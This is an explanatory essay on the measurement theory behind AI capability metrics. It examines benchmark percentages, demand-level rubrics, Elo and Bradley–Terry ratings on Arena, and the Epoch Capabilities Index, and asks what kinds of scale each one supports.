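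One response is to stop talking about "AI capability" and talk only about particular measures, each useful for some purpose. Lewis takes this option seriously but thinks it goes too far, because some definitions are plainly worse than others. It would be wrong to define musicianship as how fast a person can play notes, even though nobody can define musicianship exactly. People can also rank some differences. For example, the United States and North Korea differ more in how democratic they are than Iceland and the United States do. Judgements like these could support a claim that AI improved more this year than last, if the difference was large, but not that it improved twice as much. For practical questions, Lewis recommends more specific evidence. For example, we could look at incidents and insurance premiums to find out whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk.

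### The precedent of temperature

The history of temperature gives some reason for hope, because temperature was also at first only a matter of hotter and colder. Early thermometer makers faced a circular problem. Liquids expand at different rates as they warm, and the rates are not proportional to each other, so a mercury scale and an alcohol scale give different readings. To find out which liquid expands evenly, we would need to know the true temperature, which would require a thermometer we already trusted. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people chose a standard liquid by convention.

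The philosopher Hasok Chang gives a different account, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Scientists began with crude ways of ordering things from hot to cold. Instruments refined that ordering and made the concept of temperature more precise, which allowed more exact tests of theory, and better theory led to better instruments. Chang calls each round an "epistemic iteration". The process was circular, but not viciously so, because each round corrected earlier results while keeping much of them, and theory and instruments came to fit together better.

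Lewis thinks that AI measurement may be at an early stage of the same process. Researchers can reset AI systems and remove parts of them to see what changes. Models' errors in predicting text also fall in a fairly lawlike way as developers use more computing power, which might be the beginning of a theory. But measures of AI progress disagree about the shape of the curve, with one rising in a nearly straight line while another grows exponentially, whereas mercury and alcohol thermometers disagree only slightly because both liquids expand almost evenly. AI also has very few fixed points for calibration, such as the freezing and boiling points of water that thermometer makers used, and researchers keep replacing the benchmarks as models improve.

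## Percentage scores and difficulty levels

AI developers report most test results as the percentage of a benchmark's questions that a system answered correctly. These percentages are on a ratio scale when they measure the number of correct answers. Zero means no correct answers, and a system that scores 40% on a test of 300 questions got 120 right, twice as many as a system that scores 20%. But percentages are at best an ordinal measure of how good a system is at mathematics or programming.

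### Score, error rate and odds

Suppose upgrades raise one system's score on a benchmark from 2% to 4% and another's from 90% to 95%. To decide which improved more, we could compare the scores, the error rates or the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

| Upgrade | Score | Error rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 times higher | 1.02 times lower (98% to 96%) | 2.04 times higher (1 to 49, then 1 to 24) |
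| 90% to 95% | 1.06 times higher | 2 times lower (10% to 5%) | 2.11 times higher (9 to 1, then 19 to 1) |

The first upgrade doubles the score, while the second raises it only slightly. However, the second halves the error rate, which the first reduces only slightly. The odds of success grow by nearly the same factor in both upgrades, with the second slightly ahead. The gains in percentage points are 2 for the first and 5 for the second.

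Odds treat successes and failures alike, which can make them seem neutral, but this symmetry is no evidence that capability doubles when the odds do. The ratio of two systems' odds is the ratio of their scores multiplied by the inverse ratio of their error rates. Higher scores, lower error rates and higher odds all rank systems in the same order, so if order is all we can infer about capability, none of the three is a better measure of it than the others.

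A practical purpose can settle the choice. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where eliminating the last fraction of a per cent of errors may be what matters, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero might be transformative. If a company has to pay someone to fix each failure, raising the success rate from 90% to 95% halves the repairs. If a mathematician wants proofs and can easily recognise a correct one, raising it from 2% to 4% doubles the proofs. Both statements are meaningful because repairs and proofs can be counted, but neither describes capability in general.

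### Floors and ceilings

A score of zero rarely means that a system has no ability. A ten-year-old and a good maths undergraduate could both score 0% on a test of research-level mathematics. Scores also have to flatten as they approach 100%, so Lewis warns against taking a slowdown near the top of a benchmark as evidence that AI progress is slowing.

The format of the questions can change the score that a system gets by guessing. If every question has four options, a system that guesses at random will score about 25%. Suppose two systems score 30% and 40%, so that the second has 1.33 times the score of the first. A standard correction subtracts the 25% and rescales what remains to run from 0 to 100%. The corrected scores are 6.7% and 20%, so the second system has three times the score of the first.

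Mistakes in the answer key lower the score a perfect system would get. If the key is wrong for 4% of the questions and no system gives the same wrong answers, a perfect system would score 96%. The upgrade from 90% to 95% would then cut the real errors from 6% of the questions to 1%, a factor of six instead of two. Comparisons of error rates are therefore least reliable on nearly solved benchmarks, where people are most tempted to use them.

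### How the questions are spread

Even in the middle of the range, the size of a gain depends on how many questions the designers included at each difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions across ten levels of difficulty, and three successive systems can answer everything up to levels 4, 5 and 6 respectively. With ten questions at each level, the systems score 40%, 50% and 60%, and progress looks steady. With 30 questions at level 5 and five at level 6, the same systems gain 30 points and then 5. Swapping those two numbers would make progress appear to speed up sixfold. Using equal numbers of questions at every level doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide where one level ends and the next begins.

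Lizka (2026), who disclaims any real background in benchmarking, makes this argument about existing benchmarks in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, comparing their scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror that stretches some regions and compresses others. The main example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult maths problems, where a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved. A new training method could have made the system much better at mathematics, or the 60 problems could have been similar and the system learned one skill that they all required. The score is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we have to look at which problems the system solved, which means using the benchmark as a collection of test cases rather than as a measurement scale.

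Even the ranking of two systems by percentage score can be doubtful. FrontierMath has tiers of difficulty. Lizka describes one system that solved about 40% of the problems in the first three tiers and 20% in the hardest, and another that solved 60% and 5%. The second would have the higher total, but a mathematician with a hard problem might prefer the first.

Lizka still accepts using such scores to rank systems loosely and to track milestones, such as whether any system can do a certain task yet. Lizka would stop describing AI as some fraction of the way to human level, extending trend lines, or treating a jump in the score as a jump in progress. For claims about amounts, Lizka has more confidence in measures with natural units, such as how much faster people work with AI help or how much profit an AI agent makes.

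A forecast of the score itself, such as "Systems will reach 80% on this benchmark by December", is meaningful, and we can check it in December. Time lags can also be compared, even if the benchmark is only ordinal. Suppose one company's systems reach each new score eight months after a rival's, and a year later the lag is four months. Any relabelling of the scores that preserves their order leaves those dates unchanged, so "the lag halved" passes the invariance test. The claim covers only that benchmark, and the lag on another could be different.

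### General scales

Some researchers think AI evaluation can have ratio scales if people design them deliberately. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make the most developed attempt in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They agree that percentages depend too much on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, for example, averaged 62% on about 3,800 questions that mainly required knowledge of natural science. If the researchers had included each of the 699 hardest questions 500 times, the average would have fallen below 40% with no change in the model. According to Microsoft's summary of the research, *ADeLe*, one model can score above 90% on some tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on others.

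Zhou and colleagues therefore rate the questions first. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing one kind of demand a question can make. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. Each rubric has levels from 0, for no demand, to 5+, with three examples per level. In the natural science rubric, in the supplement to the *Nature* version, levels 1 to 5+ correspond to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. Knowing the basic parts of a plant is level 1, and string theory is level 5+.

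The rubric for time, called "volume", exists because test designers can make a test harder by bundling easy questions. If a system gets single additions right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. A system that gets single additions right 95% of the time will do so 60% of the time. Bundling turns a 5-point gain into a 25-point gain, although the arithmetic is no more advanced.

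OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on all 18 rubrics. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions per rubric and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. Agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good.

To measure a model's ability on one rubric, Zhou and colleagues discard questions that make a higher demand on another rubric. They plot the model's success rate on the remaining questions at each level and fit an S-shaped logistic curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B on natural science, that level is 4.3. Adding more level-5 questions to the test would lower the model's average score but would hardly move the curve. The result also doesn't depend on which other AI systems were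 tested. Item response models estimate ability from many systems' answers at once, so old estimates can change when new systems are added.

The ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the ratings. A random forest combines many decision trees, which use yes-or-no questions such as "is the logical reasoning level above 3?" They compared these forests with a fine-tuned language model given the text of the question, and with random forests given numerical summaries of its words. The table shows each method's average AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5.

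| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

Predictions based on the demand levels were about as good as the fine-tuned model's on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. Their probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Microsoft reports "~88% accuracy" on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. The closest figure in the 2025 paper is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which doesn't mean that 88% of predictions were right. The AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks.

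### Whether the levels form a ratio scale

Zhou and colleagues say they designed their scales as ratio scales, with an absolute zero. They want to be able to say that a level-6 question makes twice the demand of a level-3 question. They argue that psychologists can use interval scales because no human has zero ability, but that it makes sense to start from zero for AI systems because their computing power can go all the way down to none.

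For some rubrics, level 0 is a plausible zero. Adding up a grocery bill, for example, requires no knowledge of natural science. A zero is less plausible for volume, where level 0 covers anything that takes less than a second and the higher levels end at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 minutes. Time in minutes is already a ratio scale, but these levels follow its logarithm, and the zero of a logarithmic scale depends on the unit. Going from level 2 to level 4 multiplies the time by 100 rather than doubling it.

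Even with a true zero, the ratios between levels depend on how we number them. If we relabel levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, "no demand" is still zero and the order is unchanged, but the old level 4 is now four times the old level 2 instead of twice. To justify preferring the original numbers, we need a reason to think that the steps between those levels are equal.

The fitted curves do not supply one, and they don't use the zero either. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds of success is

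log odds = a × (ability − demand),

where a is the steepness of the curve. Adding 10 to every ability and every demand would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the equation treats the levels as an interval scale at most. Zhou and colleagues suggest that doubling the demand can be understood as halving the log odds. That doesn't match their own curves. For a model with an ability of 4.3, the log odds are 2.3a at level 2 and 0.3a at level 4, which is about an eighth as much. In fact no curve that crosses 50% could follow the halving rule everywhere. At 50% the log odds are zero, and halving a positive number over and over never gets to zero.

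The better argument for treating the steps between levels as equal is based on human populations. While designing the knowledge rubrics, Zhou and colleagues looked at how many people reach each stage of education and how much they specialise. They concluded that roughly a tenth as many people can answer at each level as at the level below, and used this as a rule of thumb for every rubric. The steps from level 2 to 3 and from level 4 to 5 are then equal because each makes success about ten times rarer.

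If the levels followed this rule, I think they could form a ratio scale. Suppose one person in 100 can answer a level-2 question and one in 10,000 can answer a level-4 question. Then success at level 4 is as rare as passing two independent level-2 tests in a row, which is a reasonable meaning for "twice the level". But the scale would measure rarity among people. If ten times as many people studied chemistry at university, undergraduate chemistry questions would drop by about one level, even though an AI system would need the same abilities to answer them.

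It is also doubtful that the levels follow the rule. GPT-4o assigned them by comparing questions with verbal descriptions and examples, without data on how many people can answer each question. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics show only an ordinal scale, but point out that researchers commonly treat ordinal scales with five or more levels as interval or ratio scales. This may do little harm in many analyses, but having more levels doesn't make the steps between them equal.

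The successful predictions don't help with this question, because a random forest uses almost nothing about the levels except their order. If we squared the labels to get 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the test "is the level above 3?" would become "is the level above 9?" and split the questions the same way, so the forest would make practically the same predictions. AUROC also depends only on how a predictor orders the questions. The results do show that the levels are in roughly the right order and capture much of what makes questions hard for AI systems, which is valuable to anyone deciding whether to trust a system with a new task.

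Logistic regression, which Zhou and colleagues also tried, does depend on the spacing of the levels. Researchers could test the ratio-scale claim by checking whether equal spacing predicts new results better than other spacings, or by applying the cancellation tests from conjoint measurement to the table of models and levels.

The rubrics stop at level 5, but the strongest models have some estimated abilities above that. The position of the curve above level 5 depends partly on an artificial data point that Zhou and colleagues added, which assumes no success at level 20 and carries half of the total weight in the fit. They plan to add a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10+, which annotators would use to re-rate the hardest questions.

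### Calibrating levels to the world's population

If a level is supposed to stand for a share of humanity, researchers can check it against people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) attempts this with questions from school tests, cognitive tests and one AI benchmark with available human success rates. The paper aims to replace vague claims about "human level" AI with a position on a scale that covers the whole world population.

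They defend the idea by arguing that many familiar units began as conventions. The metre was originally a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and nothing prevents us from choosing humanity as the reference for cognitive abilities. This is a good argument about units. But the people who chose the metre could already lay rods end to end, so they only had to agree on the size of the unit. A level can likewise be defined by convention as a factor of ten in human success, but whether the existing levels are that far apart is a matter of fact.

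Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population, so Romero and colleagues use language models to estimate how such a sample would score. A model receives the question, the success rate in the group that took the test and a description of that group. It then estimates the success rate for all humans, allowing for factors such as age, schooling and forgetting. To check the method, the researchers gave models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked for the success rate of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions called ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points when using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate.

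On TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for schoolchildren, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, while the subgroups' unadjusted rates correlated at about 0.83, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Extrapolating from schoolchildren to all of humanity is a much bigger step than extrapolating from some test-takers to the rest, and there are no true figures to check the result against.

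With these estimates, Romero and colleagues calculated how much rarer success becomes with each level. If the rule of thumb were right, the factor would be about 10 for every rubric. They found about 32 for volume, 17 for attention, 6.7 for metacognition (which includes judging what one knows) and 5.1 for knowledge. For comprehension and for spatial reasoning it was about 1, meaning that people found the higher-level questions barely harder than the lower-level ones. For understanding other minds, the higher levels came out easier, probably because there were too few questions for a good estimate.

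Going from level 2 to level 4 would therefore make success about 26 times rarer for knowledge and about 1,000 times rarer for volume, so an AI system at level 4 on both has not reached the same point relative to people. Romero and colleagues propose a separate factor for each rubric to correct this, and they still describe the results as ratio scales. However, they get each factor by fitting a straight line through the levels, which gives the rubric's average step but doesn't show that its steps are equal.

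They also change where the scale starts. On their reading of the original rule, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0.5, and their new formula moves it to 0. A question that one person in 100 can answer moves from level 2.5 to 2, and one that one person in 10,000 can answer moves from 4.5 to 4, so the ratio between their levels changes from 1.8 to 2. The new starting point is more natural, but a task that everyone can do may still require ability. Nearly everyone can follow a simple conversation, for example, and that takes considerable ability.

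The available human tests can't show whether the rubrics place the upper levels correctly, because only one person in thousands is supposed to succeed at those levels. The ICAR questions, for example, are multiple choice. If everyone guessed among four options, 25% would be right, and the original formula would put the question at about level 1.1 no matter how hard it was. To check levels 4 and 5, researchers would need open-ended questions and a very large number of people.

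## Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Ratings come from comparing AI systems with each other, so they do not require questions of known difficulty. Chess federations have long rated players this way, and the website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena) does it for chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

### From strengths to ratings

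Most such ratings use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player i has a positive strength s_i, and the chance that i beats j is

s_i / (s_i + s_j).

If players i and j have strengths s_i and s_j, the chance that j wins is s_j / (s_i + s_j), so the odds in favour of i are s_i / s_j. A player who wins 75% of games against an opponent has odds of 3 to 1, and so has three times the opponent's strength. Wise (2021) points out in *Elo Ratings for Large Tournaments of Software Agents in Asymmetric Games* that if each player in a line beats the previous one 75% of the time, their strengths are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on.

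To keep the numbers small, the chess rating system of Arpad Elo uses logarithms. If we write each strength as s = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, the chance that i beats j becomes

1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)).

Only the difference between the ratings matters, and every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger player | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
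| 39 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64% |
| 120 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1,400 | 3,162 to 1 | 99.97% |

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two ratings, so a chess player rated 2800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1400. If the federation added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the ratio between these two would fall from 2 to 1.58, but the gap would still be 1,400 points and the predicted odds would still be about 3,162 to 1.

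The zero point of chatbot ratings is equally arbitrary. Arena multiplies its fitted values by 400 and adds 1,000, which it describes as "purely cosmetic". According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), Arena anchored the scale by assigning one model, Mixtral-8x7B, a score of 1,114.

The opponent can also be a task. If a correct answer counts as a win against the question, the formula becomes the Rasch model of test scores. Estimates of time horizons (the length of task a system can complete) use task length in a similar way.

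### Differences and ratios fit the same results

Bradley–Terry strengths look like a ratio scale. A player with zero strength would lose to everyone, and multiplying all strengths by the same number doesn't change any prediction. "A is twice as strong as B" then means that A's odds of beating any given opponent are twice B's.

But this works only because we have defined strength as the thing whose ratios are odds. Suppose someone squares every strength, calls the result t, and changes the formula to

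√t_i / (√t_i + √t_j).

The new formula gives the same chances for every game, so it fits any set of results as well as the old one. Multiplying every t by the same number still leaves those chances unchanged, but "twice as strong" becomes "four times as strong", as happened with the squared difficulty levels. No game could show which number is right, because both correspond to odds of 2 to 1.

The same freedom affects claims about the speed of progress. Suppose a company releases three systems at yearly intervals, and each has odds of 10 to 1 against the one before:

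| Measure | First system | Second system | Third system | Second gain against the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 1400 | 1800 | 2200 | equal |
| Strength | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 times larger |
| Squared strength | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 times larger |

Progress was steady in rating points, but in strength each gain was ten times the one before. Ratings work by differences and strengths by ratios, and the results give no reason to prefer either scale. A claim that progress in "playing ability" sped up therefore needs some other reason for choosing one of them. It is safer to say that each system had 10 to 1 odds of beating its predecessor, which is true on every row.

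Match results can test whether one rating per system is enough, and which curve best converts rating gaps into win probabilities. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe a general family of models in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between two ratings. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve, and an older alternative uses the normal curve. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the logistic curve implies that A beats C 90% of the time, and the normal curve implies 91%. Telling these apart would take thousands of games. If C also beats D 75% of the time, the odds that A beats D are 27 to 1 on the logistic curve and about 45 to 1 on the normal curve. Large multiples therefore depend heavily on the choice of curve, which close contests can barely test.

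### Ratings on Arena

Chess federations update ratings after each tournament, whereas Arena fits all its votes at once, assuming that a model does not change. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of the rankings for 16–22 November 2026, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for text with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 22nd with 1488. By the Elo formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Gemini 4 Argon in 51% of votes and Kimi K3 in 56%.

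Gaps this small are hard to measure. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the ranking, and usually gets more. With exactly 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin of error would be about 22 points either way, more than half the gap between first place and 22nd. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, based on the margins of error.

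Companies can also benefit from luck by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents private testing and selective reporting on Arena. If a company tested ten equally good versions with 1,000 votes each, the highest score would on average be about 17 points too high. Arena still allows such private testing, but now marks a score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough fresh votes.

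### Where votes depart from the model

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply. If A has odds of 2 to 1 against B, and B has odds of 2 to 1 against C, then A has odds of 4 to 1 against C. Estimates of very large rating gaps depend on this rule, because people seldom observe such lopsided contests directly. During the training of the Go program AlphaGo, for example, a new version had to win 55% of 400 games against the previous best, according to Wise, which corresponds to a gap of about 35 points. A hundred such steps would imply odds of about 500 million to one for the last version against the first, which nobody could check by playing games.

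The rule fails completely in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, the best fit gives them equal strengths and predicts even chances in games whose results are certain. Preferences between chatbots can also form cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes these cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons. A voter might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity, and C to A for brevity.

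Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the product rule on 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes hardly any better than Bradley–Terry did, so cycles do not seem to be Arena's main problem. The product rule failed most clearly between related models. In 7,797 decisive votes between two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, the larger one won 64.7%, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. The Elo gap was 105 points based on the head-to-head votes and 73 points based on the shared opponents.

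Bakshi and colleagues measured this effect as a multiplier on the rating gap between two models. Relative to unrelated pairs, the multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. At 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The researchers suggest that people compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more consistently. A smaller set of votes from 2025 also gave multipliers above 1 (1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, in the same order), though these estimates were much less certain.

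Correcting for the effect barely changed the ranking. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and no model moved more than 8 points in the 2024 data. But claims about a company's progress usually compare its own models. If the company added up head-to-head gaps between successive releases, progress could look faster in a year of many closely related versions than in a year of a few new generations, even if the total improvement was the same.

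#### Ties

The basic model doesn't allow for ties, but Arena's voters often choose one. Ameli and colleagues describe the usual solution of counting a tie as half a win for each side. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B and loses the other 40, while C wins 20 of 100 votes against D and ties the other 80. A and C both score 60%, so each gets a lead of about 70 points. If we discard the ties instead, A's lead is unchanged, but C's becomes infinite because C never lost.

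More elaborate statistical models estimate the chance of a tie separately. In one, voters call a tie whenever the difference they perceive is below some threshold, so ties are most common between evenly matched AI models. Ameli and colleagues found that two standard statistical models of this kind had errors above 10% on Arena's ties, and got a much better fit by letting the tendency to tie vary between pairs. Bakshi and colleagues found that versions of the same AI model tied in 44% of votes, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When they counted ties as half wins instead of dropping them, the multiplier for such versions fell from 1.37 to 1.19.

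#### Opponents and prompts

If the product rule held exactly, adding or removing an opponent would change the other ratings only through chance. When it fails, a model's rating partly reflects which opponents it faced. Suppose A and B are even head to head, but A does better against terse models and B does better against wordy ones. Adding more terse models would put A ahead in the ratings, although neither A nor B had changed.

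Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Leaderboard Hacking* by showing that Bradley–Terry rankings behave similarly to the Borda count, a voting system that in effect ranks candidates by their average chance of beating the others. In about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, including or excluding one family of models could move another model by one to four places relative to the rest. Having fewer votes explained only some of these moves. Arena reweights its votes because some pairs meet more often than others, but this cannot correct for opponents that are not on the site.

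Prompts matter in the same way. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. When they ranked the models separately by language family, the top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, one of the five, came last in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of the groups were small, so part of the movement may be noise.

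Moondra and colleagues also report that 72% of decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. This is weaker evidence of conflicting groups than it sounds, because votes can cancel even when every voter has the same tastes. If the quality of two models' answers varies and one model wins 64 of 100 votes, its 36 losses cancel 36 of its wins, so 72 votes cancel in total.

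The mixture of prompts also changes over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. The prompts in these comparisons were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. Voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if their own company's model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added terms to its rating model to correct for both biases, but these don't remove the change in prompts, so ratings from before and after May are not quite comparable.

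The order of the top models can change with the kind of task. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in Arena's separate index for agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, but seventh in the text ranking that week. Gemini 4 Argon ranked 11th in the agent index and second in the text ranking.

#### Style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings and bullet points. Arena's remedy, which LMArena's *Arena-Rank* includes in its published code, is to add features of the two answers to the model. In simplified form,

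log odds = difference in strength + b × difference in style,

where b is the estimated effect of style on votes. The resulting strengths describe votes between answers with the same length and formatting.

Adjusting ratings for style is useful for people who care about content, but it changes what the rating means. The adjusted odds are for a hypothetical contest, and somebody has to decide which features count as mere style. A table can make an answer easier to use, for example, so removing its effect may remove some real quality. Votes are evidence of how strongly people respond to tables, but not of whether tables should count towards capability.

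### Games and work

The aim of a game is to beat the opponent, so the odds of winning are close to what people mean by being good at it. Work usually has some other aim. Suppose two systems both translate contracts accurately, but readers prefer one 95% of the time because its sentences are slightly smoother. Its Bradley–Terry strength is then 19 times the other's, although either translation would do for most clients. Two systems could also get nearly equal ratings when only one can find serious security flaws, if they split the votes evenly on everyday questions and hardly any voters ask for security work.

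Odds also depend on both the size of an advantage and its consistency. If two runners average 9.9 and 10.0 seconds over 100 metres, and each runner's times vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, the faster one wins about 76% of races, a gap of 200 Elo points. If the standard deviation is 0.05 seconds, the faster one wins about 92%, and the gap grows to roughly 430 points, though that runner is still only 1% faster on average. We can see this because we can time the runners, but we have no separate measure to check a chatbot rating against.

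Even in chess, winning odds can stop being a good measure of skill. The best programs no longer lose to people, and no finite rating gives a player a 100% chance of winning. When top programs play each other from the standard starting position, they draw most of their games. Suppose one program wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the rest. If draws count as half wins, it scores 51%, which is a lead of only 7 Elo points even though it never lost.

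Organisers of computer tournaments therefore start many games from positions that favour one side, and let each program play both sides. Suppose the same program now wins 30 games, loses 10 and draws 60. Its score is 60% and its lead is about 70 points, ten times as large as before, though only the starting positions have changed. Some players would say the new positions reveal a difference in skill that the draws had hidden. Others would say they test a different skill, since neither program would have reached such positions in a normal game.

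## Capability indexes built from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can compare AI models only over a narrow range, because its scores have a floor and a ceiling. To cover a wider range, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic keeps its own internal version. On the public index, the best models improved almost twice as fast after the spring of 2024 as before. This compares two rates, so it makes sense only if the index is an interval scale.

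### From benchmark scores to capabilities

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They started with 1,324 scores of 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the possible pairs. Some scores come from the organisation's own tests and the rest from outside sources, which may give models different prompts or tools. Each benchmark counts as one percentage, even MMLU, a test of general knowledge with about 16,000 questions. The formula for a model's expected score is

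score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which also converts Elo gaps into winning chances. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If it is one unit above the difficulty, it should score 73% when the slope is 1 and 95% when the slope is 3. Benchmarks with steep slopes tend to have questions of similar difficulty, so a model that can answer some of them can soon answer most of them.

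Models that have taken several benchmarks connect those benchmarks to each other. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and only model B has taken both:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested |
| Model B | 88% | 27% |
| Model C | not tested | 73% |

B is two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. A is level with the easy benchmark and C is one unit above the hard one. So C is four units above A, although they have no benchmark in common.

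The slopes are also estimated by comparing models that were tested on the same benchmarks. If two models score 50% and 73% on one benchmark, and 50% and 88% on another, the second benchmark must be twice as steep. No set of numbers fits the real scores exactly, so the calculation finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the total squared error plus a small penalty for extreme values.

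Ho and colleagues point out that if each benchmark counts once, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence on the results, even though no model had answered any new questions.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

As with Elo ratings, only the gaps matter, so the zero is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving the slopes leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The scores therefore determine capability only up to a change of the form ax + b, so somebody has to choose the zero and the unit.

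Ho and colleagues fix their scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 set of commonsense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For its public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is 46% higher on the first scale and 15% higher on the second. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5 would be 67% higher. All of these scales fit the benchmark scores equally well, so none of the percentages measures how many times more capable GPT-5 is.

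The developers of the index acknowledge that its scores are hard to interpret. Epoch AI's guide to the index describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves", and Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. They suggest comparing differences in score with the gap between two familiar models. For example, o1-mini's score of 2.16 is about halfway between GPT-4's 1.60 and GPT-5's score. That fraction is the same for any choice of anchors. But the comparison doesn't help much with predictions, since few people could list what a model would be able to do if it were ahead of GPT-5 by twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

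The upper anchor has changed slightly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it was originally GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting, and the plan was roughly to keep both anchors as new benchmarks were added. Later versions of the index assign 150 to GPT-5 on its high setting, which had previously scored 149.63. Epoch AI's published scores for models released up to August 2026 still use anchor values of 130 and 150.

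Each update recalculates the other models' scores, so they can change even though two models' scores are held fixed. The table compares scores from an early version of Epoch AI's index with those in its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025. All three models are on their high reasoning settings.

| Model | Release | Early version | December 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
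| o1 | December 2024 | 140.65 | 142.28 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 144.25 | 146.76 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 149.63 | 150.00 |

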